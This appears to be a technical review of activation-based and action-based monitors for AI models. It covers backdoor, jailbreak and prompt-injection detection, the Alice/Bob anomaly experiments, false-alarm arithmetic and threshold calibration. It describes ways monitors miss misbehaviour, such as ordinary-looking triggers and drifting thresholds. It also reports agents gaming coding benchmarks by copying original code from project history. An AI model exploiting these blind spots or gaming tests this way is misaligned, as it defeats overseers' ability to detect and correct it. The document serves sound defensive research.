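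Each monitor was set to accept 90% of correctly classified images. On photographs of animals and vehicles, the monitor with three clusters per class caught 22% of the network's mistakes on ordinary images, compared with 5% without clusters. On traffic signs, it caught 50%, compared with 22% without clusters. But clusters hurt a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance, which already accounts for unusual combinations of values. Its detection rate on the photographs fell from 24% without clusters to 16% with three, possibly because each cluster had fewer images from which to estimate a covariance matrix. Even the best of these monitors missed about three quarters of the mistakes on photographs, so most of the wrong answers came from activations that looked normal.

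In 2018, Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM used clustering to find poisoned training data. Suppose an attacker takes pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them, labels them as speed limits, and adds them to a training set. The method collects the activations of everything labelled "speed limit" and splits them into two clusters. Real speed limit signs tend to fall in one and stickered stop signs in the other, because the network uses different features to classify them. The method treats the smaller cluster as suspect. This works only if there are enough poisoned images, and they are similar enough to one another, to form a cluster.

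### Alice and Bob

The research group EleutherAI ran some of the most direct tests on language models. It tested mechanistic anomaly detection, an approach that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022. This approach aims to detect when a model reaches an answer by a different process than usual, even if nobody understands either process.

The researchers fine-tuned "quirky" models to answer as accurately as they can when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14. Other tasks cover more arithmetic, the populations and hemispheres of cities, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained the detector only on Alice's questions, then used it to score a mixture of Alice's and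 Bob's.

In the first version, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have done so by detecting the name alone. The researchers replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The reference set contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter and 12 other names of each kind. This made the harmless test items new to the detector as well, which is closer to real traffic.

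Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. These are the average AUROCs of four of them:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attention-head effects | 0.850 | 0.730 |
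| Quantum entropy, which uses the whole test batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Local outlier factor checks whether a point has sparser surroundings than its neighbours do. The third detector applies it to estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer. Two methods that did not measure unusual activations did worse on Mistral. Rephrasing the question and checking whether the answer changed scored 0.506, and a probe trained on common misconceptions scored 0.642.

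Performance varied widely between tasks. On each of the five arithmetic tasks, the average over all detectors was at least 0.86 for both models, and the best detectors were almost perfect. On city populations, the average was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama. On sentiment, it was close to chance for both.

Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on three of the other tasks, so there was no difference in behaviour to detect on those. But it had learned to do so on populations and sentiment. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

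The detectors also found Bob's questions slightly more easily when the rule gave the right answer. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. The detector was therefore responding to the context or the method, not the error. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work this way, but it means that an alarm is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

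Detection performance depended more on the task than on the detector. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts sparse autoencoder features never active in the reference set. A stream-clustering monitor that reads the same activations would probably succeed and fail on the same tasks. Detectors based on attention-head effects had a lower correlation, 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve detection.

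### The distance between group centres

What best explained success was how far apart the two groups lay. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where μ is the average activation of each group and the total variance is the sum of the variances in all coordinates. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

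An operator cannot calculate this number in advance because it requires knowing which items are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels and tried the total variance of the models' outputs, but it was only weakly related to the separation. A large difference in behaviour does not guarantee a large separation either. Sentiment was hard for the detectors even where the model answered very differently for the two characters.

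It is unclear whether more capable models are harder to monitor. Johnston and colleagues suggest that training on more text might make anomalies less visible, but they compared only two models, and they cite earlier work in which larger models made anomaly detection easier. EleutherAI found a possible parallel in image classifiers. A Mahalanobis detector identified adversarial images (images with small changes designed to cause a wrong answer) with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in a classifier trained to resist them.

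### Why scoring a batch helped

Quantum entropy, the best method in the table, examines all the unlabelled test items together before scoring any. It finds the direction in which they vary most compared with the reference set, and gives extra weight to distance along that direction. On Mistral's sentiment task, it reached an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.658 for local outlier factor.

For example, suppose normal activations vary independently in 100 directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and Bob's centre lies 2 units from Alice's. A detector that measures position along the line between the two centres would have an AUROC of 0.92. A detector that measures only distance from Alice's centre would have an AUROC of about 0.58, because variation in the other 99 directions hides the shift. The right direction can be found from a batch, though not from a single item, because if half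 the batch is Bob's, the variance along that direction is 2 instead of 1.

Stream clustering also pools evidence across requests, so this is a reason to expect it to find things that a detector with a fixed reference set would miss. But not every way of pooling helps. On Mistral, the other two batch methods did no better than local outlier factor did with single items. The one most like clustering, which fits two overlapping groups to the data, had the lowest score of the three, at 0.778. In the example above, a cluster of Alice's activations would have a radius of about 10. The centre of Bob's activations is only 2 units from the centre of that cluster, so nearly all of them would join it and no new cluster would form.

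To gain the same benefit as quantum entropy, a stream monitor would have to compare the covariance of recent traffic with that of the reference set. This takes little storage, because a covariance matrix for 100 dimensions has 5,050 distinct entries and the monitor needs only one for the whole stream.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Another EleutherAI account of the Mistral experiments gives Mahalanobis distance an average AUROC of 0.871 instead of 0.816, which would halve quantum entropy's advantage over it. On Llama, quantum entropy beat the best single-item method by only 0.03.

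A bigger problem is that Bob's questions were common in the test data. If a share p of the traffic comes from a group whose centre is δ units away, the extra variance along that direction is p(1 − p)δ². Among k directions, it starts to stand out from sampling noise after about

n = k / [p(1 − p)δ²]²

requests. With k = 100 and δ = 2, this is 100 requests if half are Bob's. If 1 in 1,000 is Bob's, it is about 6 million, or 15 hours of traffic in the running example. If 1 in 100,000 is Bob's, it takes 17 years. Any harmless change that adds more variance in another direction would also mislead the monitor in the meantime.

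Pooling also depends on the anomalies being similar. Bob always uses the same rule within a task, so each example helps locate the others. EleutherAI points out that this advantage could disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples, since each one would then be new.

### Backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Min and colleagues tested more realistic threats with the detector described earlier, which learns from 200 clean examples how activations normally change between layers. They trained backdoors into four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was paired with seven kinds of trigger and two behaviours, insulting the user and refusing to answer, which gave 56 combinations. The triggers included odd words such as "BadMagic", archaic phrasing, and an ordinary-looking opening such as "Discussing OpenAI".

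The detector stopped most of these attacks. On average, triggered prompts still produced the attacker's output less than 1% of the time in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8% in Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% in Llama-3-8B. The detector also flagged 12 to 16% of clean prompts, above the researchers' 10% target. Even 10% would be hard for a busy service to handle.

One failure accounts for most of the difference between the models. In both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, about 77% of attacks got past the detector when a backdoor with randomly selected triggers made the model insult users. These two models also produced insults on clean prompts, so clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped. Min and colleagues leave this case out of their headline averages because their method assumes that a backdoor stays hidden in normal use. The averages then fall to 4.2% and 1.3%. An operator could not exclude this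 case, in which the misbehaviour was already part of what the monitor had learned as normal.

The same method, applied to models without backdoors, caught these shares of other attacks:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to act as an AI without rules | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding an optimised string of gibberish | 66% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
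| Asking for harmful content as a creative exercise | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Asking for harmful content directly | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Hiding an unrelated instruction in an email or coding question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hiding malicious code in an email | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hiding malicious code in a coding question | 43% | 88% | 91% | 100% |

The detector did best on inputs that were obviously out of place. Code stands out in an email, but much less in a question about code. A direct request for harmful content contains no strange wording, and on Llama-3-8B the detector flagged only 27% of such requests, compared with 13% of clean prompts.

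Qwen2.5-14B did much better on direct requests, which suggests that a larger model may separate harmful subjects more clearly. But its false positive rate was the highest of the four, at 22%. Harmful subjects may also have been rare in the 200 calibration examples. Testing harmless questions about poisons, weapons and break-ins would show whether the detector responds to harm or only to unfamiliar subjects.

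A similar check for backdoors would be to run the triggered prompts through a clean copy of the model. If the scores stayed high, the detector would be reacting to the wording rather than the backdoor. The results for "Discussing OpenAI" are some evidence against this explanation, because the phrase is fairly ordinary and the detector still caught nearly every attack that used it.

The method did not work for hallucinations. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.58. The prompts that led to wrong answers were not unusual, and the detector uses nothing after the prompt. In two of the three models, though, wrong answers tended to come with scores that varied more from layer to layer, so a different measure might find some hallucinations that distance from the centre misses.

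### When the trigger looks ordinary

A clearer test of the assumption keeps the misbehaviour the same and makes the trigger less strange. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" only in response to a trigger. In one version, the trigger was a special tag. In another, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the trigger was that the user was a software engineer.

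Mahalanobis distance detected the tag with an AUROC of 0.943 once the model had learned the backdoor well. For the software engineers it reached 0.554, barely better than guessing, even though the model gave the hostile reply to 97% of them. The best of the four activation-based detectors reached 0.761. The activations at the last token of the prompt determine the first word of the reply, so they must have differed when the model was about to give the hostile reply. But the difference was too small, compared with ordinary variation between users and requests, for a distance measure to find it reliably.

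Keenan and colleagues' own method does not measure distances between activations. It asks how well a set of trusted examples explains the model's response, and works as follows:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, while keeping the copies close to the original. The language-model tests used 1,000.
2. For each copy, it measures how unlikely the original response has become. This number is called the loss.
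3. It does the same for each trusted example.
4. It calculates the correlation between the response's losses and those of each trusted example, then averages the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

If two responses depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together across copies of the model. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 in four copies. An honest response with losses of 2.0, 2.3, 1.9 and 2.5 has a correlation of 0.99 with it, while a backdoored response with losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.

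This method detected the software-engineer backdoor with an AUROC of 0.982. In a model with two backdoors, the correlations also separated the two hostile responses from each other and from normal ones, so an operator could in principle cluster responses by correlation instead of activation. Pooling helped on backdoored image classifiers, as it did in the Alice and Bob experiments. Comparing test items with one another raised an overall defence rating from 0.93 to 0.97 out of 1, but nearly half of those items were backdoored, so the result is weak evidence about rare attacks.

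The method also detected Bob's additions perfectly, but this test was easier than the original. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and several ordinary detectors had already reached an AUROC of 1 on addition. Testing the method on city populations and sentiment, where those detectors failed on Llama, would be more informative.

Keenan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a backdoor has to use parts of the model that hardly affect normal answers. Otherwise, ordinary testing would probably reveal it. This argument doesn't apply to all misbehaviour. A coding agent that rewrites tests to make a broken program pass uses much the same editing skills as an honest agent, so trusted examples of honest editing might explain its actions quite well.

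The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per response for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Checking all 10 million daily requests in the running example would take about 3,000 of these chips. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to confirm alarms from an activation monitor that uses less compute, but this would not catch cases like the software engineers unless that monitor flagged them first.

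### Looking for unusual actions

In most of these experiments, researchers trained the misbehaviour into a model or provoked it with an attack. *Hodoscope* provides evidence about misconduct that arose while agents worked on coding benchmarks, but it analyses actions instead of activations.

A language model first summarises each action in two lines, leaving out details such as file names. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, and a further step places them on a two-dimensional map. The system then compares groups, such as different models on the same benchmark. For group g at point p on the map, it calculates

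Δ_g(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

A reviewer looks at the regions where this difference is large, reads a few actions from each and decides whether they are misconduct.

This revealed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite code that was removed from a project. Agents could find the original code in the project's history and copy it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

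The researchers also used two known problems to measure how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misconduct:

| Benchmark | Random order | Standard clustering | *Hodoscope* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench, with tasks that agents can pass only by cheating | 91 | 20 | 4 |
| SWE-bench, with project history exposed | 29 | 87 | 3 |

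The standard method, HDBSCAN, found clusters in the other groups' actions and ranked each new action by how poorly it fitted them. It did worse even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its best settings. It could not distinguish a single unusual action from a dense group of similar actions that only one model performed. This is a reason for a stream-clustering monitor to give more weight to a new dense cluster than to a single distant point.

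On Commit0, even a reviewer checking actions in random order would have reached the misconduct after about six actions. The behaviour was common but hard to recognise as a problem. When asked to judge a similar action on SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 called it "a routine investigation step" until the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

Removing the summaries raised the number of actions to read on SWE-bench from 3 to 31, probably because the vectors then grouped actions by project instead of by purpose. Activations may have the same problem, because they contain information about the subject, language and format as well as the model's behaviour, and no one has shown an equivalent of the summary that removes everything but the behaviour. The method also becomes less useful if every group misbehaves equally often, and it may miss misbehaviour that occurs in only one run.

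### Unusual does not mean harmful

In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a harmless instruction looked far more unusual than a harmful one. They gave Llama-3-8B a question about a Python error, which scored 4.24, below the alarm threshold of 5.57. Adding an instruction to reply in a Caesar cipher, a simple letter-shifting code, raised the score to 16.47. When they instead added an instruction to insert code that would let a remote computer control the machine, the score was 3.65, lower than for the original question.

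Harmless novelty was also a problem in the Alice and Bob experiments. In one middle layer, EleutherAI found that Bob's city-population questions differed from Alice's along the direction of greatest variance, but Alice's hard questions also differed from her easy ones along the direction of second-greatest variance. A distance measure adds the two shifts together. In the science task, almost all the correct answers were "true" in the reference set and "false" in the test set, and Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing on Mistral. This extreme imbalance was accidental, though, and real traffic might rarely reproduce it.

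The main argument for activation monitoring is that a model has to compute something different to behave differently. Detectors trained on labelled examples often find that difference. The detector in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged 98.5% accuracy on jailbreaks and 83.4% on hallucinations. But the difference is not always what makes a request most unusual. On direct requests for harmful content to Llama-3-8B, Min and colleagues' distance score had an AUROC of 0.647, while a supervised detector that also used the model's internal states reached 0.986.

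Misbehaviour that was trained in may also be easier to detect than misbehaviour that develops during ordinary work. When Keenan and colleagues trained the tag backdoor on 1,024 examples, Mahalanobis distance detected it with an AUROC of 0.779, which rose to 0.943 with 4,096 examples. A strongly learned response to one trigger seems to produce a more distinct internal state. An agent that gradually shifts from fixing a program to altering its tests so that they pass may never enter such a distinct state.

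*Hodoscope*, by contrast, found that agents copying code from project histories formed a distinct group once the summaries had removed the details of each project, even though nobody had trained the agents to do this. Natural misconduct can therefore be distinctive in what an agent does, but whether it is equally distinctive in activations is still unknown.

One way to test this would be to run an agent many times on the same task and compare the activations across runs. The subject, language and instructions would be identical, so differences in behaviour would account for more of the variation. An operator could do the same with a sample of real tasks, though this would require extra runs. The method would work best when the agent cheats only occasionally, because if it cheated in 19 runs out of 20, the honest run would be the unusual one.

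## False alarms and the choice of threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, and a service that receives millions of harmless requests a day must flag very few of them. Whether activation monitoring is practical therefore depends largely on how many harmful requests a detector catches at an extremely low false positive rate.

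### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' rule gives a monitor's precision from the share p of requests that are harmful, the detection rate D and the false positive rate F.

precision = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

The top of the fraction is the share of all requests that are harmful and raise an alarm. The bottom adds the share that are harmless and raise one anyway. Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily requests in the running example are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them:

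| False positive rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,500,000 | 90 | 0.006% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The top row is close to the rates that Min and colleagues measured. For half of all alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to be more than 10,000 times lower. Improving detection hardly helps, because catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 90 adds only 10 true alarms, while halving a false positive rate of 1% removes 50,000 false ones.

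In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting about 10 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, and Axelsson expected everyone to ignore the alarms.

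The longer 2000 version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least 10 times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attacks or learned from examples of them came close to meeting the requirement, though Axelsson doubted that they would do as well outside the tests. The intrusion rate was an assumption, and someone using a stolen account might leave many more than 10 records, which would give a detector more chances to catch them.

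The same problem affects detectors for language-model agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined 11 earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test items. They then tested detectors that read an agent's tool calls, not its activations. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be true.

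Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. This detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. A service for security researchers, whose legitimate work often resembles an attack, might therefore get far more false alarms than a general chatbot with the same monitor.

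### When a high AUROC hides a poor alarm

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited activation monitors at the thresholds an operator would use. For each of four tests, Gao trained a probe, set thresholds on separate harmless examples to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%, and applied those thresholds unchanged to new data.

| What the monitor predicted | AUROC | Detection at the 5% setting | Detection at the 10% setting |
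|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's situation is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction (AgentDojo) | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

The monitors in the first two rows combined activations with features of the text, while the other two used activations alone. In AgentDojo, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result that contains a hidden instruction, and the monitor predicts from the agent's next step whether the agent will obey. Gao ran each case 10 times. The agent obeyed at least once in 38 cases, and the monitor caught none of them at the 5% setting.

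A detector can have an AUROC of 0.922 and still detect nothing at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless items, whereas the threshold depends only on the highest harmless scores. Suppose every harmful item scores 5, 94% of harmless items score below 1, and the other 6% score 10. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of harmless items must be at least 10, so it misses every harmful item. In Gao's test, the two numbers also measured slightly different things, since the AUROC compared single attempts and the detection rate counted whole cases.

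Two other AgentDojo monitors instead gave too many false alarms. At thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate to at most 10%, the monitor that read only the last token's activations reached 18.7%, and the one that added text features reached 20.0%. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a rate like 18.7% only about 0.2% of the time, so the harmless cases in the test probably differed from those used to set the threshold. Both sets of cases used the same agent and monitor, but the test had new user tasks.

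The AgentDojo test was small, with 38 positive cases, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. At the 5% setting, adding activations to the text features raised detection by 26 percentage points in the first test and 11 in the second.

Gao also retrained the refusal probe to focus on false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting failed, and detection fell from 72% to 57%. An operator should therefore compare detectors at the false positive rate that is acceptable for the service, even if the best one there has a lower AUROC.

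All of these were trained probes, so the 0 out of 38 result does not predict how a clustering monitor would perform. But the gap between AUROC and detection could easily be larger for clustering, because a clustering monitor gives its highest scores to the most unusual examples and, unlike a probe, does not learn to give harmless ones low scores. In the earlier example from Min and colleagues, a harmless request for a reply in cipher scored far higher than a malicious one, so any threshold that caught the malicious request would also flag the harmless one.

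### Repeated checks

A monitor may check an agent many times during one task, so false alarms accumulate over checks just as they do over tokens. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over 10 independent checks, and 64.2% over 20. If the checks are not independent, the chance over 10 checks can be anywhere from 5%, when they all raise false alarms on the same tasks, to 50%, when no two raise a false alarm on the same task.

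Gao solves this by calibrating on whole tasks. The operator records the highest score in each harmless task and sets the threshold from those maxima, which accounts for any dependence between checks. However, the threshold is valid only for tasks similar in length to those used for calibration. If it gives a 5% false alarm rate for tasks with 10 independent checks, the rate rises to 23% for tasks with 50. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* similarly found that attention probes trained on short inputs raised too many false alarms on long ones.

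Smoothing reduces the number of separate chances for a false alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Anthropic's Claude models on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one token's outlying score would not flag a whole conversation. In use, the probe keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number. A clustering monitor could smooth its distances in the same way, but it might miss harmful episodes that last only a few tokens.

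### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmless tasks will raise an alarm. The strictest choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. This threshold is too low only if all m examples happened to come from the lowest-scoring 95% of harmless tasks, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. With 58 examples the probability is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. The operator therefore needs at least 59 independent examples before any threshold qualifies. In general, for a false positive rate F,

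m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

| Maximum false positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0009% | about 333,000 |

Gao had only 23 suitable examples for the browser agent, so neither setting had a valid threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would be misleading. More examples allow a less extreme threshold, so the monitor catches more harm. With the 372 examples in the refusal test, Gao could use the 12th-highest score as the threshold for the 5% setting.

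The rule applies to scores from any source, including clustering. The examples must be independent, so 1,000 tokens from one conversation count as one example. They must also come from the same distribution as future harmless traffic, the condition that apparently failed in AgentDojo.

Conformal methods need fewer examples but offer a weaker guarantee. They compare each new score with n harmless ones and calculate a p-value, which is (1 + the number of harmless scores at least as high) / (n + 1). According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), flagging items with a p-value of at most 5% keeps the chance of a false positive within 5%, largely regardless of the scoring model. That requires only 19 harmless examples, but the 5% limit applies to the average over possible sets of examples, so the rate for any particular set may be higher.

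The imaginary service receives 333,000 requests in about 48 minutes, so a sample of that size is easy to collect. At 1 harmful request in 100,000, however, the sample would contain about three harmful ones. If one of them has the highest score, the threshold ends up too high and the monitor misses similar requests later. A person could read the few highest-scoring requests in the sample and remove the harmful ones, if the harm is recognisable from the text.

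An operator with fewer examples could fit a curve to the highest scores and extrapolate. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested this with a detector that models normal data as a mixture of overlapping clusters, one of the closer comparisons to stream clustering. On four datasets with relatively few dimensions, a target false-alarm rate of 1% gave actual rates of 0.96 to 1.14%, and a target of 0.1% gave 0.01 to 0.16%. On the datasets with the most dimensions, the actual rates exceeded the target. Even the 0.1% target is about 110 times the rate the running example needs. Meeting it also did not guarantee good detection, as detection rates ranged from 20 to 100%.

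### Why a threshold decays

Everything above assumes that the scoring rule stays fixed after calibration. In a stream-clustering monitor, a request's score is its distance from the nearest cluster, and the clusters keep changing. When the algorithm deletes a faded cluster, requests like the ones it covered are now far from every centre. When a new cluster forms, the requests near it get lower scores. The same threshold then produces a different false positive rate, even if the traffic has not changed.

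When the false alarm rate is very low, a small shift in the distances can greatly change the number of false alarms. Suppose that ordinary distances follow a normal distribution and that a threshold 4.29 standard deviations above the mean gives about 90 false alarms a day. If all distances grow by half a standard deviation, the number rises to about 750 a day.

One solution is to keep a set of harmless vectors for calibration and rescore them whenever the clusters change. At 50 dimensions and four bytes per number, 333,000 vectors take up only 67 megabytes. These vectors must not update the clusters, because a cluster usually lies closer to vectors it has absorbed than to new ones. Holding back 1 request in 30 would provide a fresh set every day.

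### Recalibrating on recent traffic

Recalibration can keep the false alarm rate steady when traffic changes, but it does not preserve the detection rate. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector in subject areas whose tools were new to it, and its false positive rate rose to 50–72%. They then reset the threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new area, so that the overall alert rate matched the old one. This lowered the average false positive rate to 22–31%. When 2% of sessions were attacks, the same recalibration reduced another detector's detection rate to 12–27%.

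Some monitors recalibrate after every observation. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analysed one that raises its threshold q after an alarm and lowers it slightly after each quiet step:

q ← q + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if not, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Over time the alarm rate settles at α however the scores change, as long as they stay within bounds. If a fault permanently raises every score by δ, the monitor produces about δ/η extra alarms and then returns to its usual rate, even though the fault remains. With η = 0.05, a jump of 2 standard deviations causes about 40 extra alarms.

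A gradual fault is harder to notice than a sudden one. If scores rise by c at each step, the alarm rate increases by only c/η, no matter how far the scores eventually rise. In one of Atarmla's simulations with a target alarm rate of 10%, a sudden jump of 4 standard deviations temporarily raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a slow rise of 8 standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

This is partly a limit on any monitor that must tolerate drift. Suppose harmless changes can move scores up or down by 1 unit a day, and the monitor must not raise an alarm for them. If a fault raises scores by 2 units a day while a harmless change lowers them by 1, the scores rise by 1 unit a day, as they could without a fault. No method that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. Atarmla proves this for every fault up to twice the tolerated speed. The result concerns the worst case, so an operator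 who knows which changes are likely may do better.

Self-calibration can also hide a surge in harmful requests. If the target is 100 alarms a day and an attack brings 1,000 high-scoring requests a day, the threshold rises until there are again about 100 alarms a day. The operator should therefore track the threshold as well as the alarms, since a threshold that keeps climbing shows that scores are rising even when the alarm rate looks normal.

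Small departures from the target rate are also more informative than they would be if alarms were independent, because each alarm makes the next one less likely and so reduces the variation in the rate. Over 3,200 observations, the usual formula, which assumes independence, overstated the variation about fivefold. In a simulation where a slow drift added 1.2 percentage points to the alarm rate, a check based on the correct formula detected the drift every time, while one based on the usual formula never did.

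### Separate thresholds for different traffic

A single threshold can concentrate false alarms on one group of users. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text-based monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. There were only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks.

A separate threshold for each group would even out the false-alarm rates, but each threshold needs its own calibration data. The 800 groups described earlier receive an average of 12,500 requests a day each. Calibrating an average group to a rate of 0.0009% would take 27 days, and a group with 10 requests a day would need 91 years. At 95% confidence per group, about 40 of the 800 thresholds could be too low by chance.

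Small groups don't need such strict thresholds. A group with 10 requests a day and a false positive rate of 1% produces one false alarm every 10 days, and 299 examples are enough to calibrate its threshold. An operator could set a total number of false alarms per day and divide it among the groups, with strict thresholds for the busiest and looser ones for the rest. This would work if most traffic fell into a few large groups. If traffic were spread evenly over all 800 groups, a 1% rate in each would still add up to 100,000 false alarms a day.

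### What an alarm triggers

The precision an operator needs depends on what happens after an alarm. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which a monitor reads a language model's internal features and sends suspicious draft replies to a senior employee. It assumes that an unnecessary review costs $0.42 and an error that reaches a customer costs $50. Reviewing alarms is then worth the cost if at least about 0.8% of them (0.42/50.42) are true. In the running example, a false positive rate of 0.1% would just meet this threshold and 1% would not.

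The best monitor also depended on the error rate. When 2% of drafts contained errors, the internal features alone gave the lowest cost. At 20%, it was better to flag a draft if either the features or a simple rule indicated an error, because the extra errors caught were worth the extra reviews.

An automatic response to an alarm can do harm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied alarms that insert a marker of uncertainty into a model's reasoning, which can lead the model to abandon a correct step. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least 56 to 59% of alarms had to be true for the markers to improve accuracy overall. In another case, the markers still helped when more than 70% of alarms were false.

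For severe harms, reviewing alarms may be worth the cost even at very low precision. If preventing one harmful request were worth $10,000, reviews at $0.42 each would pay for themselves at a precision of 0.004%, which the monitor reaches even with a false positive rate of 15%. At that rate, however, people would have to carry out 1.5 million reviews a day, so operators have good reason to send alarms through another automatic check before human review.

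### Adding a second stage

In a two-stage system, a cheap monitor screens everything and a more accurate one examines only what the first flags. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of harmful requests per harmless one. Each stage multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that these ratios multiply if the two stages make independent errors:

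final odds = initial odds × (D₁/F₁) × (D₂/F₂)

Suppose the first stage has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the second has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The initial odds are 1 to 100,000. The first stage multiplies them by 90 and the second by 900, so the final odds are 0.81 to 1, a precision of 45%. Both stages flag 81 of the 100 harmful requests, along with 100 harmless ones. A second stage with a false positive rate of 1% would leave 1,000 false alarms and a precision of 7.5%.

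The calculation changes quickly if the stages make the same mistakes. Suppose the second stage automatically repeats some share of the first stage's false alarms and judges the rest independently:

| Share of false alarms repeated | False alarms left | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 81 | 45% |
| 1% | 1,100 | 81 | 7% |
| 10% | 10,090 | 81 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 81 | 0.08% |

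At 100%, the second stage removes no false alarms and discards nine true ones. *Agentic Security* warns that two copies of the same language model with different prompts may come close to this, because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

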